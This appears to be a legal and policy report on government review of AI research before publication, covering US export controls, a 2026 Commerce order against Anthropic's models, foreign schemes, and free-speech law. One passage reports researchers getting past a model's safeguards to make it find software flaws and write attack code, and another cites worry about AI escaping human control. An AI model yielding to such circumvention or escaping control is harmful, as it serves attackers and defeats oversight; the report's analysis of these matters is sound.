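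A group that loses the exclusion can still publish its paper legally if the sponsor consents and the authors post it for everybody, because the exclusion for published work then applies. The loss mostly hurts the group in the months before publication, when it has to decide who may attend its meetings.

Researchers who voluntarily submit a manuscript for government review keep the exclusion, as long as they follow any limits that result. A professor who accepted an invitation to show the NSA a paper before publication would therefore probably not lose the exclusion for that reason alone.

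The State Department runs a separate and stricter system for military technology. An AI paper about guiding a particular missile might fall under it. The system's own exclusion for fundamental research covers only accredited American universities.

### The abandoned control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most powerful AI models on the Commerce Department's control list. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations but exempted weights that a developer had already published. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

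Companies never had to comply with the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of some AI model weights. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts that the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". The Harvard Law Review treats the control as gone. The rule didn't require anyone to submit a paper about a model.

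### The measures of June 2026

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary review of AI models. Officials were to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before showing it to other trusted partners.

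The order states that this part of it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new AI models. "Publication" here refers to publishing models, and the sentence doesn't mention papers. The disclaimer prevents officials from treating the voluntary scheme as a licensing law, but another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already had under other laws.

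The Commerce Department used such authority ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

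The department had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export, issued without public rule-making. Just Security notes that the department has regularly used such letters for chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter, according to the Miami Herald.

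The letter's legal basis was weak. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology. Four members of Congress asked the department in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether it had followed that law's consultation and public-notice process, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence use.

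Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. Users see the model's answers but not its weights or source code, and the department had earlier said that potential access to technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some dangerous answers might themselves count as "technology", but thought it very unclear whether using a model remotely is an export.

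The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic trained a new filter, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A legal technology firm with Canadian staff had already sued, but Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court.

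The doubts about remote access do little to protect papers, because someone who reads a manuscript describing a method learns the method, which is clearly a release of technology. An "is informed" letter about an unpublished training technique could therefore have a stronger legal basis than the letter about Fable did, if the department could connect the technique to a use that the rules allow it to restrict. Such a letter could immediately stop a company from discussing the technique with its own foreign staff.

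The regulations exclude published work, however, so they would no longer apply to the technique if the company had posted it before the letter came. Nobody seems to have tested what would happen if the letter arrived a day before a planned posting. Under the text of the rules, the company would have a good argument that it could still publish the technique, even though it could not tell one foreign colleague about it in private. Few companies seem likely to publish on the strength of that argument.

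The June measures have already affected some publications more directly. As part of its new commitments to the government, Anthropic promised to give officials its threat-intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models, "in advance of publication". The company didn't say that officials could delay or change a report. The classified testing scheme could also affect publications, because the government produces the test results and can classify them. A developer who learned a classified score could not put it in a paper.

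Critics doubt that the voluntary scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after the action against Anthropic. The think tank considers the export order an implicit threat to every other developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts more emphasis on gaps, since a developer can still decline to take part. Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October.

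### One paper, four authors

A hypothetical paper explains how to train a language model to find exploitable flaws in common software. It includes code but no weights, and nothing in it is classified. Any one of four people could have written it.

A professor with a federal grant can normally post her paper when she likes. Her foreign students can work on it under the exclusion for fundamental research, but she could lose that exclusion before she writes the paper if she lets a company sponsor veto it. If she believes the result needs classification, she must send it to the relevant agency and protect it for up to 30 days while officials decide. A secrecy order might also stop her from publishing if her university's patent office files an application before the paper is out and a defence agency asks for the order.

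A researcher at a defence contractor must get written approval before publishing, as the contract requires, unless the contracting officer has already declared the project fundamental research. The researcher must ask before submitting to a conference, because the reviewers are outsiders. The officer can refuse without classifying anything. While the restriction stands, the work also doesn't qualify for the fundamental-research exclusion from export controls, so the researcher may need a licence to discuss any controlled parts with a foreign colleague. If the researcher ignores these rules, the employer could lose the contract.

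**A company researcher** whose employer paid for all the work is legally almost as free to publish as the professor, because no federal official has to approve the manuscript. But the company has kept its method confidential, so the fundamental-research exclusion doesn't protect its internal discussions, and an "is informed" letter could restrict them immediately. In practice, the company's own managers review her paper, and they may be thinking about competitors or about how the government will react to their next model.

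**A government employee** who wrote the paper as part of his job needs his agency's approval, and the agency can decline to publish its own work. He may also need approval for a paper he writes at home if the subject is close to his official duties or to secrets he has seen. Under export regulations, his work can still count as fundamental research after his agency's ordinary review, while a professor's work would lose that status if he gave a private sponsor similar control.

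If the four wrote the paper together, the professor would have to wait until the contractor and the government employee had their approvals, even though she could publish freely on her own. Either agency could keep the paper off a preprint server without classifying it.

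## How do other countries require approval before publication?

Australia makes it a crime to publish certain military technology without the defence minister's approval, regardless of who funded the work. China and Russia leave most of the review to the author's university or institute. The European Union and the United Kingdom mainly control what researchers send abroad before a paper is public. All these systems began before governments worried much about AI, so whether they cover a given AI paper often depends on definitions written for missiles, microbes or encryption.

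| Scheme | Who must apply or report | Usual wait | Heaviest penalty | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, publication offence | Anyone publishing listed military technology | 15 working days, or 35 if sensitive | 10 years in prison and a fine of A$825,000 | No known prosecution over a paper |
| China, secrecy review | Authors at universities and institutes | Varies by institution | Death, in the gravest cases of passing secrets abroad | Scholar accused of trading data for publication, 2025 |
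| China, software flaws | Makers of the affected product | Report due in two days; publication waits for a repair | Fines | Alibaba's cloud company, 2021 |
| China, origin of COVID-19 | Authors of any paper on the subject | No time limit reported | None reported | Notice at Fudan University, 2020 |
| Russia, expert certificate | Authors at universities and institutes | Varies by institution | Life in prison, for treason | Hypersonics researchers in Novosibirsk |
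| European Union, export licence | Anyone sending listed technology outside the EU | Varies by country | Varies by country | Dutch bird flu paper, 2012 |
| United Kingdom, export licence | Anyone sending listed technology abroad | Mostly under 60 working days | 10 years in prison | No known prosecution over a paper |

### Australia's publication offence

Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012, as amended in 2024, makes it an offence to publish certain military technology without the defence minister's approval (Australian Government, 2024). The technology is listed in Part 1 of the Defence and Strategic Goods List. Part 2 covers dual-use technology, which also has civilian uses. Anyone who wants to publish Part 1 technology that is not already lawfully public must apply to the minister, who may approve if publication would not harm Australia's security, defence or international relations.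 The minister must give reasons for refusing. Journals and password-protected sites both count as publication, even behind a paywall, according to Charles Sturt University's policy for its researchers.

Authors can publish dual-use technology without approval unless the minister forbids a particular publication. Each ban can last up to 12 months, and the minister can issue a new one when it expires. The head of the Defence Department can impose an interim ban of up to 90 days while the minister considers the matter. Knowingly breaking either ban carries the same maximum penalty as publishing military technology without approval.

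These bans seem to be rare. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls Summary Report* (2026) records none in the year to June 2026. That year, officials assessed 83% of ordinary export applications within 15 days and 88% of sensitive or complex ones within 35 days. These figures cover all exports, not just papers.

Australia exempted dual-use papers from the approval requirement because universities objected to the original law. The Australian Department of Defence's *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2020), which the former intelligence inspector Vivienne Thom conducted in 2018, reports that a steering group found the burden on researchers too heavy. Parliament narrowed the offence of publishing without approval to military technology in 2015. During the review, the Defence Department told Thom that the security situation had worsened and that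 it wanted stronger control of sensitive dual-use technology, as well as power over some technology that was not on the control list. Michael Shoebridge of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, told her that AI was among the dual-use fields that the rules did not yet regulate.

The government sided with Thom against the department, according to Times Higher Education's *Defence chiefs' push for more control over research rebuffed* (2019). Tesch and Samuel raised the problem of unlisted technology again in a second review, *Independent Review of the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012* (2023). They saw no sign of serious, deliberate breaches so far, but argued that the list would always lag behind new technology. They recommended a provision covering the supply of unlisted technology that might harm the national interest. The publication offence still applies only to what is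 on the list.

Cryptographers have had more trouble than most researchers because encryption is on the dual-use list. They can publish a finished paper freely, but may need a permit to share unfinished work with a colleague abroad. The Defence Department gave them unrestricted permits for a time and then withdrew them, according to iTnews' *Defence dumped unrestricted crypto research permits without warning*. Computerworld reported that Thom suggested the government consider bringing back a less restrictive scheme, though she didn't go as far as the researchers wanted.

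### Australia's exception for research

Until September 2024, Australia exempted only basic research, meaning work without a specific practical aim. It now exempts applied research too, according to the Australian Department of Defence's guide for researchers, *Fundamental Research & Nationality* (2024). To qualify, researchers must intend to publish their results or work in a field where people ordinarily would. The results must also be free of any restriction on disclosure connected with the security or defence of Australia "or any foreign country". The guide gives a study of general cybersecurity techniques, published in open journals, as an example of exempt work.

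The exception covers most academic AI research, which usually has a practical aim. But it applies only to "technology", which here means information, and the Act treats software separately. An Australian group might write a paper on training a model to find software flaws and attach its code. If the dual-use list covered the code, the minister could apparently forbid the code's release but not the paper's.

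Australian researchers who agree to delay publication can also lose their exemption from export controls until the delay ends. The Department of Defence's *Defence Export Controls (DEC) Guidance and Examples* (2024) counts any written understanding that limits disclosure for security reasons, even if it is not legally binding, but does not count an oral one. A laboratory could therefore lose its exemption by agreeing in an email to hold back a result at a government's request. American researchers who volunteer a manuscript for government review keep their exemption. The Australian rule gives researchers a reason to refuse a request for delay, or to agree to it only orally.

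The 2024 amendments made it an offence to supply listed technology without a permit to some foreigners inside Australia, so losing the exception now matters more. Supplying it to citizens of the United States, the United Kingdom and about 30 other countries is largely exempt, but supplying it to a Chinese doctoral student is not.

### Secrecy review in China

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires public bodies to check information for secrets before releasing it. Universities and research institutes typically do this with a form, which the author completes before submitting a paper and a supervisor or secrecy office signs. In most cases no official outside the institution reads the manuscript, so this is not quite pre-publication review. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Chinese MOST guidelines for research conduct* require researchers to comply strictly with rules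 on security and confidentiality, but leave the details to those rules.

The data behind a paper can need separate approval. In 2018 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a strict approval process for sending scientific data abroad, according to Caixin Global's *Scientific Data Could Be Trapped in China Under New Rules* (2018). A news report reposted by the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute said the rules required a new authority's approval for any research bound for an international journal. But Prest, an analyst for the British Council, expected little direct effect on British collaborations with China, though he advised academics to register their data with the authorities before publishing. An AI paper that describes a training method but keeps the data set private would presumably have less trouble than one that releases the data.

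In May 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, accused a university scholar of giving sensitive data to a foreign organisation in return for chances to publish in well-known journals. The account comes from the ministry, as reported by the state newspaper Global Times in *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar providing sensitive data* (2025). The accusation concerns data sent abroad, not the contents of a paper.

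### The order on COVID-19 papers

In spring 2020 the Chinese government quickly added central approval to these local checks. A notice dated 7 April required both the university's academic committee and the education ministry's science and technology department to approve any study of the origin of the Covid-19 virus. The rule covered preprints and blogs as well as journals, according to a report reposted by Technology Times. Committees were to judge other Covid-19 papers for "academic value and timing".

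*Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research, amid US-China row on virus origin*, a CNN report carried by KVIA, says that two universities posted notices of the policy and then took them down. Journalists found the policy only because the posts had briefly been public. Officials chose the subject while China and the United States were quarrelling over where the virus came from, so the main purpose was probably not to protect the public from dangerous knowledge. But a willing ministry could issue a similar notice about, say, AI methods for code-breaking without a new law, if universities were used to obeying.

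### The 48-hour rule on software flaws

China's rules on software flaws are closer to what governments now want from AI companies. Three agencies issued them in July 2021, and they took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days (The Record, *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). *Cybersecurity 2026* (Chambers and Partners, 2026) still lists the duty and says it binds companies that run networks, a group that the law firm Garrigues believes includes most businesses.

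An independent researcher doesn't have to meet the two-day deadline, but normally may not publish a flaw until the product's maker has a fix ready. Anyone who thinks it necessary to publish earlier must first assess the flaw with the maker and report to the authorities. The rules also forbid publishing tools made to exploit a flaw, and giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker. The rules cover flaws however they are found, including those found by an AI model.

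Part of the Chinese rule is ordinary coordinated disclosure, in which a product's maker learns of a flaw before the public does. But the ministry learns of it almost as soon as the maker, usually long before users are protected. A 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that reports to the ministry also reached an office of the Ministry of State Security. This gives Chinese intelligence early access to flaws, similar to the early access the NSA reportedly wants to AI-backed code-breaking. However, the Chinese rule concerns flaws in products. It fits a mathematical weakness in an encryption standard less easily, because a standard has no single maker to report or repair the problem.

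The best-known case came within months. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program built into much of the world's software, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain it, as the security profession's usual standards call for. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not told the ministry promptly. The penalty was mild, but it made clear to other companies that they were expected to report flaws to the ministry promptly.

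### Limits on travel from China

China's newest restrictions apply to AI researchers rather than their papers. Since early 2026 the authorities have limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg reporting. By late September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Bloomberg's anonymous sources linked the policy to fear of losing technology and talent, particularly after the American company Meta bought the Chinese AI firm Manus, a purchase Beijing later forced it to undo.

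China followed the private instructions with a public rule on 15 September, introducing exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Prior (2026) writes in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that officials can use the new powers to keep engineers, company founders and specialists in the country.

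A researcher under such a ban can still post a preprint from Beijing, but she misses the conference, where people explain parts of their methods that they left out of the paper. She may not be able to avoid the ban by joining by video, since a 2020 rule required Chinese academics to get the same approval for online conferences hosted abroad as for business trips, according to the Washington Examiner's *China cracks down on foreign-hosted online conferences* (2020). Conventus Law, a legal publisher, warns that a Chinese security review may also cover technical guidance and academic exchange with foreigners.

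Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warned in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that governments would be tempted to restrict researchers' travel and impose "publication blackouts" because civilian AI is so easy to put to military use. China has now restricted travel for some of its best-known AI specialists.

### The Russian certificate

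A Russian scientist usually needs a certificate before submitting a paper. A commission at the scientist's institute reads the manuscript and certifies that it contains no state secrets and, often, no export-controlled technology. Many Russian journals refuse submissions without the certificate. As in China, the reviewers are mostly colleagues, and the wait depends on how often they meet and how cautious they are.

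In October 2015 *Nature* reported that Russian security officials were becoming more involved in reviewing research before publication. A biology institute at Moscow State University had told its staff to get approval for every article, conference talk and poster from the university's First Department, an office connected with the Federal Security Service. The government had widened its definition of sensitive science earlier that year. Mikhail Gelfand, a bioinformatician at the university, compared the practice to Soviet times, when authors who wanted to publish abroad had to certify that their result was neither new nor important.

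In Russia, a certificate clearing a paper for publication doesn't guarantee that its author is safe from prosecution. In 2022 and 2023 the authorities arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight at an institute in Novosibirsk and accused them of treason. Their colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute's commission had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks and found nothing restricted. In 2024 courts nevertheless sentenced two of them, Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, to 14 and 15 years in prison. The trials were closed, so outsiders can't tell how much the published work contributed to the convictions. Still, Russian authors have good reason to withhold more than the commission requires.

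### Export licences in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 requires a licence to send listed technology outside the EU, including by email. It exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work not mainly directed at a practical aim, much as Australia did before 2024. A theoretical paper on why neural networks learn would probably qualify for the exemption, but a paper on a better way to break into computers probably would not, even if university researchers wrote it for an open journal. Member states issue the licences and set their own penalties.

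British rules are similar. According to the Department for International Trade, a manuscript is not in the public domain until it is published, so an author needs a licence to send controlled research to a reviewer abroad. The requirement ends once the paper is published. American rules, by contrast, let authors send such a manuscript to foreign editors and reviewers without asking permission. The British exemption for basic research covers only dual-use technology, not anything on the military list.

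The rules are less clear when an author uploads a preprint without peer review, because the upload both exports the work and makes it public. The Netherlands took a strict approach in 2012, when it required an export licence for a paper on bird flu. A 2002 Act discourages this approach in Britain by allowing ministers to restrict ordinary scientific communication or publication only as far as necessary. The UK Government (2008) noted in its export order that the minister had considered the freedom to communicate and publish research.

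A British licence could take longer than many authors would like. In early 2026, officials completed 92% of applications in the newer of their two licensing systems within 60 working days, or about three months, according to the UK Government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). They refused about 5% of standard licences in 2025. As in Australia, these figures are for exports generally, and probably few of the applications were for papers.

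### What the schemes share, and whether they name AI

All these schemes rely heavily on authors or their employers to notice that a rule applies. An Australian author must recognise her own work on a long technical list, and a Chinese or Russian author must fill in a form before anyone checks the work. Officials rarely have to refuse permission, but the rules can still have a substantial effect, because the people most likely to ask are careful, and some of them probably drop a subject before applying.

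The Australian, European and British lists mostly come from the same international agreements, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Australia replaced its list in 2024, and the changes brought it into line with those agreements (Australian Government, 2024). The list's ten dual-use categories include computers, sensors and information security, but not AI. The nearest entry is an old one for "neural computers", machines whose hardware imitates nerve cells, and it doesn't cover a language model running on ordinary chips. An AI paper can still fall under the rules because of its subject, such as missile guidance or breaking encryption, but a paper on a general method for making models more capable usually would not.

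China lists some AI methods in a separate catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. In 2020 it added several kinds of speech and language technology, and systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. The catalogue is meant for transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a recommendation system abroad, but a professor would probably need only her university's secrecy form to describe the same method in a journal.

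## Would mandatory review of AI papers survive a free-speech challenge?

A US law that made AI researchers get permission before publishing would probably fail in court if it covered the whole field. Such a requirement is a prior restraint, which American judges consider the most serious way to infringe the freedom of speech protected by the First Amendment. A narrow law, such as one covering only working attacks on encryption in current use, would have a better chance.

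*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) is the fullest study of this question for AI. Both authors want the government to restrict dangerous AI, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the legal obstacles to secrecy.

### Papers, code and weights

A research paper is speech. Mark and Scher find broad precedent for protecting academic work and expect courts to protect company research too, though perhaps less strongly. Company research may be protected just as strongly, however, because the weaker protection for commercial speech mainly concerns advertising, and a paper explaining a training method isn't advertising merely because a company paid its author.

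Code is harder to classify because people can run it as well as read it. The best-known appeal decision is *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, a program of less than four printed pages and a set of instructions in English, then asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. Officials said he needed one for all three. They did not concede that the paper was exempt until after he sued.

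The judges ruled for Bernstein by two to one. The majority held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is expression when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority answered that source code has to be translated before a computer can run it, and that speech doesn't lose its protection because it also has a useful function. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct, since most people who receive it want to use it and very few want to discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

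IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* lists the opinion as withdrawn. The court withdrew it the same year, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger panel never ruled. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* instead treats a 1997 decision by the trial judge, also in Bernstein's favour, as the leading case. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere.

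Researchers lost the first rulings in two other encryption cases of the 1990s. In 1996 a judge in Washington let the government require a licence to export a disk of encryption code, though the engineer Philip Karn could freely export the same code as a printed book. In 1998 an Ohio judge ruled against Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs, on the grounds that such code was "inherently functional". An appeals court disagreed in 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Mark and Scher report that courts have since often upheld restrictions on software, including restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns. Courts are therefore more likely to protect an AI paper that describes a software flaw than any attack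 code attached to it.

Mark and Scher think courts would protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights. They argue that nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, and that the numbers instruct a machine, not a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Ninth Circuit expressed "no opinion" on object code in a footnote, because Snuffle involved none, though Mark and Scher say the court refused to protect it. The comparison might still persuade a court. But interpretability researchers study particular parts of trained models and share weights so that others can check their findings, which looks much like Bernstein's use of code.

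### The near-total bar on blocking particular speech

When the government tries to stop one identified publication, courts start from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration had asked for injunctions against two newspapers that were publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions on Vietnam. The government lost six to three. In a brief joint opinion, the Court said that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not justified this one.

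The standard that lawyers usually quote comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart could not say that disclosure would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute this wording to the whole court. Justice William Brennan was stricter, requiring proof of something comparable to endangering a troop ship already at sea and rejecting even a temporary order based on what "could" or "might" happen. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no injunction at all.

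It is less clear whether an act of Congress would have changed the result. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he would not allow an injunction without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had twice refused to give the president such a power. Together with the three dissenters, that makes five of the nine justices who either sided with the government or gave weight to the lack of a law.

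Such a law was at issue eight years later in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The government asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to stop a magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and said all his information was public. Judge Robert Warren found that some of the concepts were not public, and that it had taken skill to select and combine the rest. He doubted the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need a large industry and many scientists to build the bomb. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner.

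Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but the mistake could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might help bring about a nuclear war. He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, because those documents were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing nuclear weapons data. He found that the government had met Stewart's standard and granted the injunction.

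At the time, an article in the New York Law Journal attacked the distinction based on the statute, because the Atomic Energy Act's wording closely resembled that of the espionage law the government had invoked in 1971. But the Atomic Energy Act lets the government ask for an injunction, and White had pointed out that Congress had not provided that remedy against newspapers in the espionage laws.

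The order kept Morland's article out of print for more than six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. The Progressive had asked the appeals court to rule that Warren had acted improperly and that the act's secrecy provisions were too vague, but the court never ruled. Warren's decision is therefore a weak precedent, though it is the best one for a government that wants to stop a technical paper. Almost every good methods paper helps its readers avoid blind alleys, so only the extreme danger of the hydrogen bomb keeps the decision from applying much more widely.

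### The looser standard for licensing with safeguards

Courts have sometimes accepted a system in which everyone must submit material before release, provided that officials work quickly and a judge has the last word. The U.S. Supreme Court set out these requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland had convicted a Baltimore cinema owner for showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors, although the state admitted that it would have licensed the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set three conditions. A censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect it. Any restraint before the judge's decision must be brief and of fixed length. The judge must make the final decision promptly.

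Maryland's system met none of these conditions. In the one reported case that gave dates, a distributor waited four months for a first court ruling and another two to win the case. The justices pointed to a New York procedure for books as a better model. Under it, a hearing came one day after the two sides had set out their case, and the judge ruled within two days of the hearing's end. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same conditions to Chicago and found that the 50 to 57 days officials could take before going to court was too long.

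The export rules in Bernstein's case failed for similar reasons. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the Ninth Circuit considered hardly any limit. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court. The 90-day deadline still applies, but the exemption for published research mostly avoids the constitutional problem.

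A licensing law for AI papers would therefore need a much narrower standard than "national security", defined clearly enough for authors to know whether it covers their work. Officials would have a few weeks at most to sue to block a paper, and if they missed the deadline, the authors could publish. If they sued in time, the government would have to prove its case to a judge, who would have to rule within days. The judge might have to hear some of the evidence in private, as Warren did.

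Even a scheme with all these features might fail. Brennan, who wrote the *Freedman* opinion, said in 1971 that it was "not in point" when the government wanted to suppress protected speech on security grounds. The film censors were looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and the safeguards existed to stop them from banning anything else by mistake. A correct paper on code-breaking is entirely protected speech. On Brennan's view, a quick and fair procedure wouldn't make suppressing it lawful, and the government would still have to prove the kind of harm required in the Pentagon Papers case. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to settle this, because the export rules failed even the easier *Freedman* test.

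A law could also require authors to show officials a paper before publication without letting the officials block it, like the NSA's proposed first look. If authors could publish the same day, the requirement would hardly be a prior restraint, though they might object to the government forcing them to hand over unpublished work. The longer the law made them wait to publish, the more it would look like a licensing requirement.

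### Mark and Scher on classifying AI research

Mark and Scher consider a scheme modelled on nuclear secrecy, in which agencies could classify even AI research that the government had not funded. They think a prior restraint would arise only when the government enforced the classification against a publisher. They expect courts would then presume the scheme unconstitutional and demand proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

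Mark and Scher doubt that the government could supply that proof for the danger that concerns them most, an AI system that escapes human control. People knew by 1979 what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been "no demonstration of AI destruction". They find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

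Mark and Scher are more hopeful about licences for releasing models. Courts might see these as regulating what a product does, in which case the government would need to show only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. If judges decided that such a licence restricted speech because of its content, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes meet that standard too. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training in law and peacemaking for two listed terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack.

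Mark and Scher also conclude that the executive branch cannot create a classification scheme for private AI research by itself. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher looked for existing authority in the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence, and found that it was meant to increase the supply of goods, not to keep information secret.

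The government can reasonably argue that the major questions doctrine does not cover national security, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to that field or to foreign policy. But in February 2026 the court held that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, and three of the justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. That decision makes it riskier to base a review of AI papers on an old statute, though agencies can still use the narrower powers that Congress clearly gave them.

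Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the new agency from much of the usual rule-making process. Review by the White House budget office can take up to 90 days at each of two stages, and public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days. They reasonably fear that rules made this way would be out of date by the time they took effect. But an agency that can quickly redefine which research is secret will have trouble giving authors the clear and stable standard that a licensing scheme needs.

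### The strongest case for a restraint

The best example for someone defending mandatory review would be a paper containing a practical attack on encryption that banks and hospitals still use, rather than a paper about superintelligence. Readers could use the attack at once, and nobody could make stolen messages secret again. If Congress had passed a law for exactly this situation, the government could answer White's objection and rely on Warren's reasoning about unequal risks. The delay could also end once the affected systems were repaired, so the public would still get the research later.

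This is a serious argument, and Mark and Scher barely consider it because they concentrate on AI that escapes control. It might well justify a short injunction in the right case. The government would still have to prove the danger, and its own public statements could make that harder. An author's lawyers could quote the US agencies' assurance in December 2026 that the newly found weaknesses posed no immediate and widespread threat.

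The argument also gets weaker as the subject gets broader. A paper on a cheaper way to train models might contribute to some harm years later, after many other people's decisions. Such harm is neither direct nor immediate, so it fails Stewart's standard. The 2010 terrorism case doesn't solve this problem. A published paper is addressed to everyone, while the ban in that case covered help given to, or coordinated with, particular groups and left people free to speak independently.

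Congress could instead punish authors after publication. Justice White said he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts too weak for an injunction, but he was discussing laws about military and government secrets. A law against publishing one's own discovery would restrict speech because of its content, so the government would probably need a compelling interest and a narrow rule. If the crime were publishing without permission, the law would still amount to a licensing requirement. The cinema owner in *Freedman* was convicted of showing a film without a licence, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction.

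### Requests, contracts and grants

Officials avoid most of these tests if authors agree to delay publication. A request is not a prior restraint as long as the author can refuse it without punishment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found that a Rhode Island commission had engaged in censorship even though it had no power to ban anything. The commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), all nine justices agreed that officials may try to persuade people but may not use the threat of government action to suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from a threat, judges consider the official's power over the listener, the tone of the message, whether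 the listener took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

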